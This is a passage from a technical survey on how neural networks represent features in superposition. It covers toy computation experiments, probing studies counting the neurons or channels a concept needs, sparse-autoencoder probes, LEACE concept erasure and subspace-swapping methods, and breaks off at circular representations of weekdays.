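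The choice of the threshold θ had a large effect in a less extreme simulation with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴. At a width 35% above the one the formula gives, all outputs were correct in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with an adjusted θ, but in only 2 with θ = 3/2.

These results hold for typical combinations of active features. If the threshold is 3/2 and the units must work for every combination, the width has to grow as k²·ln d, much as it does for storage.

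If a later layer has to use all the ANDs, the network must also store them. Twenty active features produce 190 active ANDs. For a million features, Vompa's formula then gives a width of about 49,000 to store the ANDs, compared with 3,060 to store the features themselves.

### One hundred functions in fifty neurons

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. The trained network shared neurons between features, whereas separate circuits would need two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. When one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to 0.

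In 2025, Braun and colleagues designed a larger test in which 50 ReLU neurons had to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for 100 features. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. The obvious solution computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. When features were rarely nonzero, the trained network had a lower squared error than that solution, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

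Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. Braun's network added the neurons' output to a copy of the input that had passed through a random embedding in 1,000 dimensions. The embedding directions were not exactly perpendicular, so the copy mixed the features slightly. To produce the correct output, the neurons had to compute

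ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M corrects for the mixing. Without M, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared. A network that had learned with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. Larger random entries in M made the loss lower, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.

A short calculation explains why the neurons had no advantage without M. Consider the 100 inputs in which one feature has value 1 and all others are 0. The correct outputs form the 100 × 100 identity matrix. The network's outputs are linear combinations of 50 neuron activations, so they form a matrix of rank at most 50. Any such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly the error from ignoring 50 features. The neurons have no constants, so the same argument works for other positive values. If features almost never occur together, no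 arrangement of 50 neurons can do better in squared error. (The absolute-value network escaped this limit because it had a ReLU after the output weights.)

The calculation also suggests that M helps by making the target stronger along some directions and weaker along others, so the network can drop the weak ones with less added error. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons concentrated on about 50 of M's directions. Their paper does not fully explain the trained network, and Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single training runs.

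In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the copy of the input, and with it M. With squared error, the network again computed only half of the functions. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

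The exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. The squares of one hundred errors of 0.1 add up to 1, the same as the square of a single error of 1. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.01.

In the trained network, between five and seven neurons respond strongly to any given feature, and each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 features. The strong input weights average 0.34, and the others are about −0.02. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the network reads each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

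To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one feature and moved them to the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. The second feature then had the strongest output in every pair they tried. They also rebuilt the network with three adjustable numbers: one value for all strong input weights, one for all weak ones and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 13% higher than the original's.

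Which neurons a feature uses hardly matters, as long as different features share few neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a code that assigns five neurons to each feature, and its loss was within 12% of the trained network's. When they designed five-neuron codes without a step to minimize the overlap between features, the loss was 67% to 90% higher than the trained network's.

This is strong evidence that the network shares neurons as described, but when a single feature is active, its output is only about 81% of the correct value, because a weaker response leaks less into the other outputs. The comparison of squared errors for individual features includes only inputs on which that feature is positive, so it leaves out most of this leakage. By the rank argument, the shared code cannot have a lower total squared error than the obvious solution when features occur one at a time.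 Its advantage therefore depends on a loss that gives little weight to small errors, even when there are many of them.

A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

### Codes in networks trained on logic

The output channels from Adler and Shavit's construction also appear in trained networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas, such as several ANDs joined by OR, and checked whether each weight was positive, negative or close to zero.

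If a network uses an output channel for x₃ AND x₆, both inputs should have positive weights into the same neurons. Each of those neurons then computes a soft version of the AND, ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − b), where b is a learned constant. Adler and colleagues found such matching patterns much more often than expected by chance and watched them emerge gradually during training. For some of the networks, they could read every code, and the formula it computed, directly from the weights.

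Most of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer, and all the tasks were simple enough to generate automatically. Training also doesn't always approach the theoretical limits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task. The model had few neurons but many parameters, and it stayed well short of those limits.

Adler and colleagues also made the formulas longer while keeping the network the same size. Accuracy broke down once the network could no longer fit enough codes with little overlap, and the networks did not seem to learn any other way to compute the formulas.

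## How many channels or neurons a concept needs in trained networks

The toy networks above represent features that researchers chose in advance. In a network trained on photographs or text, researchers can start instead from a concept, meaning a feature that people have named and can label, and count the neurons they need to detect it. The usual method has four steps:

1. Run the network on labeled examples, such as pictures with and without a dog, and record one layer's activations.
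2. Rank the layer's neurons by how useful each one seems for detecting the concept.
3. Train a probe on the top F neurons and measure its accuracy on new examples.
4. Repeat with larger values of F until accuracy stops rising.

The result is a curve of accuracy against F, and the count is the value of F at which the curve levels off. This count can be much larger than the number of dimensions the concept takes up, because a concept with a single direction takes up at most one dimension even if that direction involves hundreds of neurons.

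The number of neurons a probe needs can also differ from the number that respond to the concept. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, "in French" has direction (1, 0) and "about cooking" has direction (0.6, 0.8), so only the first neuron responds to French. If each feature is either 0 or 1, this neuron's activation is 1 or 1.6 for French texts and 0 or 0.6 for all others, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 needs only this neuron. But to recover the exact value of "in French" when its strength varies, the probe must also subtract 0.75 times the activation of the second neuron, which does not respond to French.

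The count also depends on how neurons are ranked. The simplest rule compares a neuron's average activation on examples with and without the concept. If cooking is equally common in French and English texts, this rule ranks the second neuron last. Another rule is to train a probe on the whole layer and rank neurons by the absolute size of their probe weights. This would find the second neuron, but when two neurons carry the same signal, training may split the weight between them, so that both rank too low. The first rule would rank both high, which inflates the count because one of them is redundant.

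### Channels in an image network

Agrawal and colleagues found in 2014 that most object classes in one image dataset need more than a few neurons. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended this kind of measurement to 1,189 concepts in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images labeled by scene, object, object part, material, texture and color. Most of their counts come from AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 channels.

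Probes were trained for two tasks, classification and segmentation. The classification probe predicts whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, using a weighted sum of each channel's average activation over all positions. The segmentation probe predicts where the concept appears. At each position, it adds up the weights of the channels whose activation there is in that channel's top 0.5%. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the area of their union. Only 682 concepts had the labels needed for segmentation.

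Combinations of channels did better on average than the best single channel in both classification and segmentation, and up to four times better for some colors. In the fifth layer, the combination did at least as well for 88% of concepts in classification and 76% in segmentation. Of the 133 concepts for which the best single channel did better in classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and the probes that combined channels overfitted, so these exceptions don't show that one channel fully represents the concept.

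Fong and Vedaldi then ranked the fifth layer's channels by absolute weight and trained new probes on varying numbers of the top-ranked channels. Classification performance leveled off by about 50 channels for most categories and about 15 for scenes. The segmentation score peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

These counts are coarse. Each is an average over a category, and the values of F tested for segmentation roughly doubled at each step at the low end, so the true peak behind a measured peak of 8 could be anywhere between 4 and 16. For materials and parts, the score also fell when the probe could use more channels. More channels cannot make the best possible probe worse, since it could give the extra ones a weight of 0. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training. If they are right, the 8 reflects a limit of their training procedure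 as much as a property of AlexNet.

Adding up the counts for different concepts does not show how wide a layer must be, because concepts share channels. If each of the 1,189 concepts used 50 of the 256 channels, the average channel would serve about 232 concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were each the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and for at least 30 in classification.

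How a network is trained also affects how many channels a concept involves. Fong and Vedaldi tested versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example by predicting sounds. In these networks, combinations of channels outperformed single channels by a factor of five to six, compared with two to four in networks trained on labels.

### Different tasks, different counts

A classification probe can use anything that often appears in the same picture as the concept. In Fong and Vedaldi's experiments, the classification weights for "dog" most resembled those for "muzzle" and "paw". A segmentation probe has to mark the dog itself, so a channel that responds to a nearby leash helps little. The segmentation weights for "dog" were closest to those for "cat" and "horse", which look similar to dogs. Many channels can provide some indirect evidence of a dog, which may explain why objects needed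 more channels in classification than in segmentation.

The low count for scenes may have a similar explanation. The weights for "bedroom" were very close to those for "headboard" and "bed", and a few such objects may be enough to identify a bedroom. Colors are harder to explain. Probes generally worked better in deeper layers, except for colors. A network trained to name objects may keep only weak traces of color in its fifth layer, so a probe has to combine many of them. Fong and Vedaldi did not test this explanation.

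The number of channels a concept needs therefore depends on the task, the score and the kind of probe, even within one layer of one network.

### Choosing neurons in language models

Language researchers ran into a problem with the second step, because the neurons that are best individually may not form the best set. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, studied grammatical attributes such as tense and number in BERT, a language model that represents each word by a vector of 768 coordinates. They looked for the set of at most k coordinates from which a probe best predicts the attribute. They call this intrinsic probing because it is used to find where in the vector the information is, as well as whether it is there.

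There are 294,528 possible pairs of coordinates and about 10²³¹ possible sets of any size, so nobody can try them all. A greedy search starts with the best single coordinate and keeps adding whichever one helps most. Even this requires 768 probes for the first choice, 767 for the second and so on, for a total of 37,175 by the fiftieth. (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, give 37,893, which is the total for 51 choices.)

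Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining by using a probe based on the normal distribution. For each value of an attribute, such as past tense, they estimated the mean and covariance of all 768 coordinates once. To get a probe for a smaller set of coordinates, they deleted the entries for the others. Across 36 languages, about 35 coordinates captured most of the information that the search found in BERT. About 10 were enough for fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

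Greedy search gives only an upper limit on the number of coordinates a probe needs. If the French example had a third neuron that indicated "in French" with a small random error, greedy search would pick it first because it is the best single neuron. The search would then add the first neuron and finally the second, which would make the estimate exact. It would use three neurons, although the first and second would have been enough.

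Using one probe for all sets of coordinates can inflate the count further. Stańczak and colleagues trained a single probe on randomly varying sets of coordinates so that it would work for any of them. On six attributes in six languages, they compared it with probes retrained for each set. With 50 random coordinates, the shared probe removed 21% of the uncertainty about the attribute, while the retrained probes removed 36%.

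The number of coordinates also depends on how many values an attribute can take. In the same study, information about grammatical gender was spread over more coordinates in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two.

All these counts refer to coordinates of an output vector that does not come directly from an activation function. Individual coordinates of such a vector may not mean anything, so rotating it could change the counts without removing any information.

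### Sparse probing from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues probed coordinates that come directly after an activation function in the feedforward blocks of seven Pythia language models. They tested more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

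They also compared ranking rules. These are the average scores, using the best layer for each model and feature:

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Weights of a larger probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
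| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 |

The scores of the three systematic rules never differ by more than 0.02, but this is enough to change the number of neurons needed. Reaching a score of 0.89 takes eight neurons with the first rule and five with either of the others. The search for the best set considered only 50 candidates per layer and often reached its one-minute time limit, so its counts are also upper limits.

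Gurnee and colleagues found that some features needed only one neuron. In the middle layers, individual neurons responded almost exclusively to French text or to code in the programming language Go. In the early layers, combinations of neurons represented word pairs such as "social security". Three neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases.

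A concept can also need several neurons because it combines several simpler concepts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a network could represent without any superposition by using one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe can also need many neurons because it is detecting something other than the intended concept. A probe for false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it picked up signs of an unexpected ending rather than falsehood.

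For the word pairs, they also looked at the probe's loss, which depends on how clearly the probe separates the two classes. The loss fell steadily as they added neurons, then stopped falling at a distinct point. They suggest this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature, which could be many more than a probe needs for near-perfect accuracy.

On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models. The number clearly fell with model size for programming languages and facts about people, but hardly changed for parts of speech and word pairs. For some very simple features of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

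Gurnee and colleagues propose that model size has two opposing effects on how many neurons a probe needs. Larger models can dedicate neurons to rarer features, which lowers the number needed for those features. But they can also split a broad feature into narrower ones, which raises the number. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model instead of one.

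Part of the average trend could come from the method. Each model's score comes from its best layer, so larger models have more chances to get a high score. The smallest model has 6 layers and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers and 524,288 neurons.

### Checks on the probe

A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't represent the concept. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues probed Latin words, their accuracy was slightly above 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have scored about the same. A probe may also learn the task from its training examples. For instance, if the activations merely identify each word, a probe for nouns could memorize which words are nouns.

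Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe memorizes labels. A control task gives each word a random label that is the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing in training would lead the network to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorized them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Giving every occurrence a new random label would be a weaker check, because even a probe that had memorized its training data could not predict the labels of new examples.

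Smaller probes have less room to memorize, so *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used them as a control for memorization on Llama-3-8B, a language model with a width of 4,096. A probe with 40 parameters detected the concept of ambition with at least 75% accuracy, and accuracy gains became small as the number of parameters approached 100.

However, choosing a few neurons out of many also fits the training data, since some neurons will match the labels by chance. Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones helps show how much the choice matters. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made this comparison for grammatical correctness in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words, then tested them on sentences written by linguists.

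The probes worked well with about ten coordinates, 0.01% of the total across all layers. But random sets of the same size also contained some of the information, and the advantage of the selected coordinates was largest for the smallest sets. Ten coordinates can therefore be enough to detect a concept even when many others also carry information about it.

A low count can leave out duplicate neurons in the same way. If two neurons are interchangeable, a probe restricted to one neuron uses one of them and doesn't reveal the other. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the neurons that a probe has found and searching again until no useful ones remain.

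### Neurons that the network uses

A probe can detect a concept that the network never uses. To test whether a network uses a neuron, researchers perform an ablation, in which they remove the neuron and observe the effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues set the activation of a single French neuron to 0 throughout each text. In the model with 70 million parameters, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Both models therefore used their French neurons, but the larger one depended on a single neuron much less.

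Gurnee and colleagues found neurons from which a probe could read a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but removing these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. The neurons may only respond to facts that the model has worked out elsewhere, or other neurons may do the same job. So if removing a neuron has little effect, that does not prove that the network makes no use of it.

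### Probes on sparse autoencoders

Many recent studies probe the features (also called latents) in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of neurons. If a dictionary feature matches a concept, that feature alone should be enough to detect it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features and chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

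Probes on more dictionary features did better, and dictionary size mattered relatively little. But ordinary probes on the whole activation vector usually did better than dictionary probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to pick the most promising method for each task, a dictionary probe won on only 14 of the 113 tasks. Including dictionary probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The experiment did not compare 16 dictionary features with 16 neurons, so it does not show which of the two concentrates a concept more. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons separated geographic facts better than dictionary features did.

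A probe that uses more features can also generalize worse. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and Kantamneni and colleagues then changed the language of the test sentences. They used another AI model to rank eight dictionary features by relevance. The top feature responded to mentions of living rooms, and the last to materials in scientific experiments. On the changed sentences, the probability that the probe ranked a positive example above a negative one was 0.024 higher with the top feature alone than with all eight. The set of features that works best on familiar examples may therefore include some that only exploit accidental patterns.

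*AdaptiveK* (2025) compares a dictionary with the model's own coordinates and reports that, over 35 tasks, its autoencoder concentrated information about a concept in fewer dimensions than the original model needs. However, a large dictionary has many more candidate features than the original layer has dimensions, and this alone can produce a lower count. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which core parts kept their random initial values throughout training. In some of these, the best single feature detected concepts about as accurately as the best one in a fully trained autoencoder. The paper's explanation is that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

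A larger dictionary can also increase the number of features a probe needs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries may contain narrower features that combine several concepts, so a probe for one broad concept may need several of them. Despite these problems, probes on a few dictionary features remain a common test of new methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used the top one or five features on six image datasets and on the 113 language tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

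Counts of dictionary features and neurons would not be on the same scale even in a fair comparison. A probe on one neuron receives a single coordinate of the layer, while a probe on one dictionary feature receives a value that the encoder computes from all of the layer's coordinates.

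## How many dimensions the subspace of a concept has

Counting neurons limits a probe to the coordinate axes of a layer. A probe that can use any direction never needs more directions than that, because the axes are among its options, and it often needs far fewer. Suppose a concept raises each of a layer's 768 coordinates by 0.1, and each coordinate otherwise varies independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If half the inputs contain the concept, the best probe on one coordinate is right 52% of the time. With 50 coordinates it reaches 64%, and with all 768 it reaches 92%. But the last probe uses only the sum of the coordinates, which is a single direction, so the concept takes up one dimension even though it involves every neuron.

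Researchers use four methods to find the subspace of a concept. They limit how many directions a probe can read, erase directions until probes fail, swap part of the activation vector between two inputs, or divide the whole layer into subspaces without choosing a concept first. These methods can give different numbers of dimensions for the same concept.

### Probes of limited rank

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, studied BERT and an older language model, ELMo. Their probe reduces the activation vector to r weighted sums of its coordinates and passes these r numbers to a small neural network. Training adjusts the weights in the sums and the small network together. They increased r and recorded the smallest value whose accuracy came within 5 percentage points of the best they could reach.

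The three grammatical tasks were assigning a word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, naming the grammatical relation between two words, and finding the word that another word depends on. The last column is for a control task with arbitrary tags.

| Layer of BERT | Part of speech | Grammatical relation | Word it depends on | Arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81%, r = 4 | 83%, r = 6 | 60%, r = 13 | 77%, r = 26 |
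| 1 | 84%, r = 5 | 88%, r = 6 | 71%, r = 17 | 80%, r = 128 |
| 4 | 88%, r = 6 | 90%, r = 5 | 77%, r = 13 | 80%, r = 128 |
| 8 | 88%, r = 7 | 90%, r = 5 | 81%, r = 13 | 75%, r = 256 |
| 12 | 85%, r = 10 | 88%, r = 6 | 76%, r = 20 | 68%, r = 256 |

The arbitrary tags needed high ranks, so BERT's activations do not make every labeling easy to compress. The control for the third task was less convincing because it needed only 7 to 12 dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas suspect it was too easy because it had only three labels.

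The 45 tags fit into six dimensions, and in principle even one would be enough. If class j is at position tⱼ on a line, a linear classifier can give it the score 2tⱼt − tⱼ² for an input at position t, and the nearest class always gets the highest score. Additional dimensions let the classes be further apart, so noise causes fewer mistakes. The rank a probe needs therefore depends on the noise and the accuracy required, and a tolerance stricter than 5 points could raise every number in the table. For part of speech in BERT, replacing the small network with a linear classifier changed accuracy by at most one point at the same ranks.

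Hernandez and Andreas also looked for small sets of neurons that would do the same job. They started with a ten-dimensional probe and removed BERT's coordinates one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal harmed the probe least. The part-of-speech probe still worked well with 512 of the 768 coordinates, while the probe for grammatical relations began to lose accuracy immediately. They conclude that a small subspace can involve many more neurons than it has dimensions, but they call their neuron counts an upper bound. The true numbers are probably much lower, because Hernandez and Andreas never retrained the probe after removing a coordinate. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues adapted the probe to each set of coordinates and found that about 35 of BERT's coordinates were enough for an attribute such as tense.

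To test whether BERT uses these subspaces, Hernandez and Andreas removed the three dimensions that distinguish verb forms from the last layer's vector for a hidden word. In sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", BERT became worse at choosing between "is" and "are" but not at choosing between "author" and "authors". Removing the four dimensions that distinguish noun forms made BERT worse at the noun choice but not the verb choice. BERT still predicted verbs where they belonged, with their total probability in that position falling only from 0.54 to 0.50. The test covered one layer and 39 sentences in four variants each, but it shows that a subspace with less than 1% of the dimensions can affect one specific choice.

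### Human similarity judgments

A probe of limited rank can also estimate how much of an image network is relevant to human perception. In *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) used ratings of how similar two pictures look, covering all pairs of 120 pictures in each of six sets, such as animals or fruits. For each picture, they reduced 4,096 activations of the image classifier VGG-19 to r numbers. They then predicted each pair's rating from the inner product of the two pictures' lists of numbers.

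The predictions improved little beyond 10 to 20 dimensions. For animals, six dimensions gave an R² of 0.60 and 64 gave 0.64, while an earlier method that weighted all 4,096 coordinates reached 0.74. For fruits, vegetables and furniture, even that method reached at most 0.36. A few dimensions therefore reproduce most of what VGG-19 can predict about these judgments, although its predictions are weak for some kinds of objects.

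Many concepts share these dimensions. With two dimensions, the animals formed one cluster of primates and one of everything else. With six dimensions, clusters of birds, rodents and wild cats also formed. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues found that fewer than ten dimensions were enough to sort pictures into 100 classes with at most a 1% loss of accuracy.

### Erasing a concept

A researcher can remove directions until no ordinary linear probe can detect the concept, instead of finding directions that a probe can use. For a yes-or-no concept, removing one suitable direction is enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that all such probes fail exactly when the inputs with and without the concept have the same average activation vector.

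In one half of the proof, the two groups have the same average activation. A linear probe's average output is its output for the average activation, so it is also the same for both groups. The losses used to train these probes are convex, so replacing each output with that average cannot increase the expected loss. A probe that ignores its input can therefore do at least as well as any other linear probe.

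To make the averages equal, it is enough to remove the direction δ in which they differ. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · vᵀ(h − μ) / (vᵀδ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the overall average of h and Σ is its covariance matrix. The formula subtracts a multiple of δ, which reduces the difference between the group averages from δ to 0.

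With c classes, the averages μ₁, …, μ_c can differ from μ in several directions. But if πⱼ is the frequency of class j, then

π₁(μ₁ − μ) + … + π_c(μ_c − μ) = 0

so the last difference always follows from the others. The differences span at most c − 1 dimensions, and erasure never has to remove more than that.

Iterative nullspace projection, an earlier method by Ravfogel and colleagues, usually removes more. It trains a linear classifier, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this until no new classifier does better than guessing. The best direction for classifying a concept is often not the direction in which the averages differ. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (1, 1), and within each group the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 1 and 1/4. The best classifier gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, with weights proportional to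 (1, 4). After the method removes this direction, the averages still differ by 0.73 along the remaining direction. The next classifier can use this difference, so the method removes the second dimension too. LEACE removes only one dimension and preserves h₁ − h₂, whose average is the same in both groups.

The difference was much larger in BERT. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative nullspace projection removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left a classifier able to predict the tags better than chance. Removing the extra dimensions also affected conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. Iterative nullspace projection hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11.

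Erasing a concept precisely can reduce accuracy on other tasks only slightly. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the accuracy of a linear classifier for the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B was far more harmful, raising its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on the dimensions that carry part of speech.

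The guarantee does not cover every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal average scores can differ in how their members rank. For example, suppose the score is 0 for every input without the concept. For inputs with the concept, suppose it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from the score. Yet a threshold of 1/2 classifies 95% of inputs correctly if half of them contain the concept.

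For a yes-or-no concept, the erasure count is always 1 unless the two class averages are equal, so we learn almost nothing from it about how a particular network represents that concept. It is more informative for concepts with many classes, because the averages of c classes may span fewer than c − 1 dimensions.

### Swapping part of the activation vector

A third method looks for the dimensions that carry a concept's value into the output. Geiger and colleagues developed it under the name distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

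1. State how the output should depend on the concept.
2. Run the network on two inputs with different values of the concept and record both activation vectors at one layer.
3. Rotate both vectors, replace the first r coordinates of the first with those of the second, and rotate back.
4. Continue the first run with the new vector, and compare the output with the one expected if only the concept had changed.
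5. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, until the two outputs agree on as many pairs as possible.

The number of dimensions in the concept's subspace is the smallest r for which the swap works. If r is too small, the swap leaves out part of the concept, and if it is too large, the swap also transfers other concepts, until at r = m it replaces the entire vector. Wu and colleagues later developed a version of the method that learns r together with the rotation.

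An exact swap may be impossible when feature directions overlap. In the earlier example, "in French" has direction (1, 0) and "about cooking" has direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we want to turn an English recipe, (0.6, 0.8), into a French one, (1.6, 0.8), using a French text that is not about cooking, (1, 0). Swapping along (1, 0) gives (1, 0.8), for which the exact readout of "in French" is 0.4 instead of 1. Swapping along the compromise direction (3, −1) gives (1.2, 0.6), for which both readouts are 0.75. One dimension is therefore enough if later layers only compare each feature with a threshold of 1/2. If they depend on exact values, no r works, because r = 2 also replaces the value of "about cooking".

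The method also requires a researcher to guess in advance which variables the network computes. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tried to avoid this by searching for subspaces without naming any concept.

### Dividing a whole layer into subspaces

Huang and Hahn's method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous word is "the", it cannot also be "a". They expect such features to overlap within one subspace, and features that occur together to occupy separate, perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace would then hold one variable, such as the identity of the previous word.

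For GPT-2 small, the method starts with a rotation of the 768 dimensions and cuts the result into 24 blocks of 32. If a block contains only one variable, the activations in it lie close to a few lines, and most have a near neighbor. Training therefore adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbor within every block. At intervals, the method estimates how much information each pair of blocks shares and merges pairs that share more than a chosen threshold, relative to their size. It stops when no such pair remains.

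This produced 11 to 13 subspaces in each of the four layers Huang and Hahn tested. Layer 9 had one subspace with 128 dimensions, two with 96, four with 64 and six with 32. They tested the subspaces on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. In one subspace at a time, they replaced the value with the one from the same sentence with "1701" instead of "1732". Doing this in one 64-dimensional subspace reduced the probability of valid years by about 30 percentage points, and no other subspace reduced it by more than 5.4.

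Across five such tests, they measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to almost 1 for a single subspace. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. However, they chose the best of 24 settings by its score on these same tests, and the other settings scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The results also varied between tests, and the effect of changing a person's name was spread over several subspaces.

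The sizes of the subspaces are less certain than their existence. No subspace could have fewer than 32 dimensions, because merging started from blocks of that size. The number of subspaces also depends on the merging threshold, and a higher threshold divided layer 9 into 15 subspaces instead of 13, with the same average score. A partition must assign every dimension to a subspace, even unused dimensions. In a toy network with 12 dimensions, Huang and Hahn found that two groups of features each used five, but their method gave each group six.

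In larger models, the subspaces were bigger. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with a width of 1,536, texts that contradicted facts it had learned in training. A 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model answered from those facts, and a different 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it used the text. These are more like broad channels for a type of information than subspaces of individual concepts.

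### Swaps that mislead

An intervention can make a direction look important even if the network doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this as an illusion. Suppose a layer's first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but any other value would change the output.

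Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from an input with the concept, (1, 0), into one without it, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate now has a value it never takes in normal use, and the output changes. The diagonal therefore seems to represent the concept, although the network uses neither coordinate to process it. Swapping each coordinate separately would reveal the mistake, since neither swap changes the output. Makelov and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with subspaces of more than one dimension.

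Huang and Hahn give three reasons why this illusion should not affect their results. First, they search for subspaces that share little information. In the example, the projections onto the two diagonals are always equal, so their method would not separate them. Second, they intervened on the residual stream, the vector to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening at such bottlenecks because all information must pass through them. Third, inputs with similar values in a subspace usually had something recognizable in common, such as the same previous word.

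The first reason does not apply to distributed alignment search, which chooses a rotation because it changes the output as expected. In a wide layer, the method can search many combinations of an inactive direction and an unused one, so a small r is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the swapped vectors resemble ordinary activations and the result holds for inputs that were not used to find the rotation.

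### Circles and curves

Some concepts need more than one dimension because of their shape, like the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. On an ideal circle, day j has the coordinates

(cos(360°·j/7), sin(360°·j/7))

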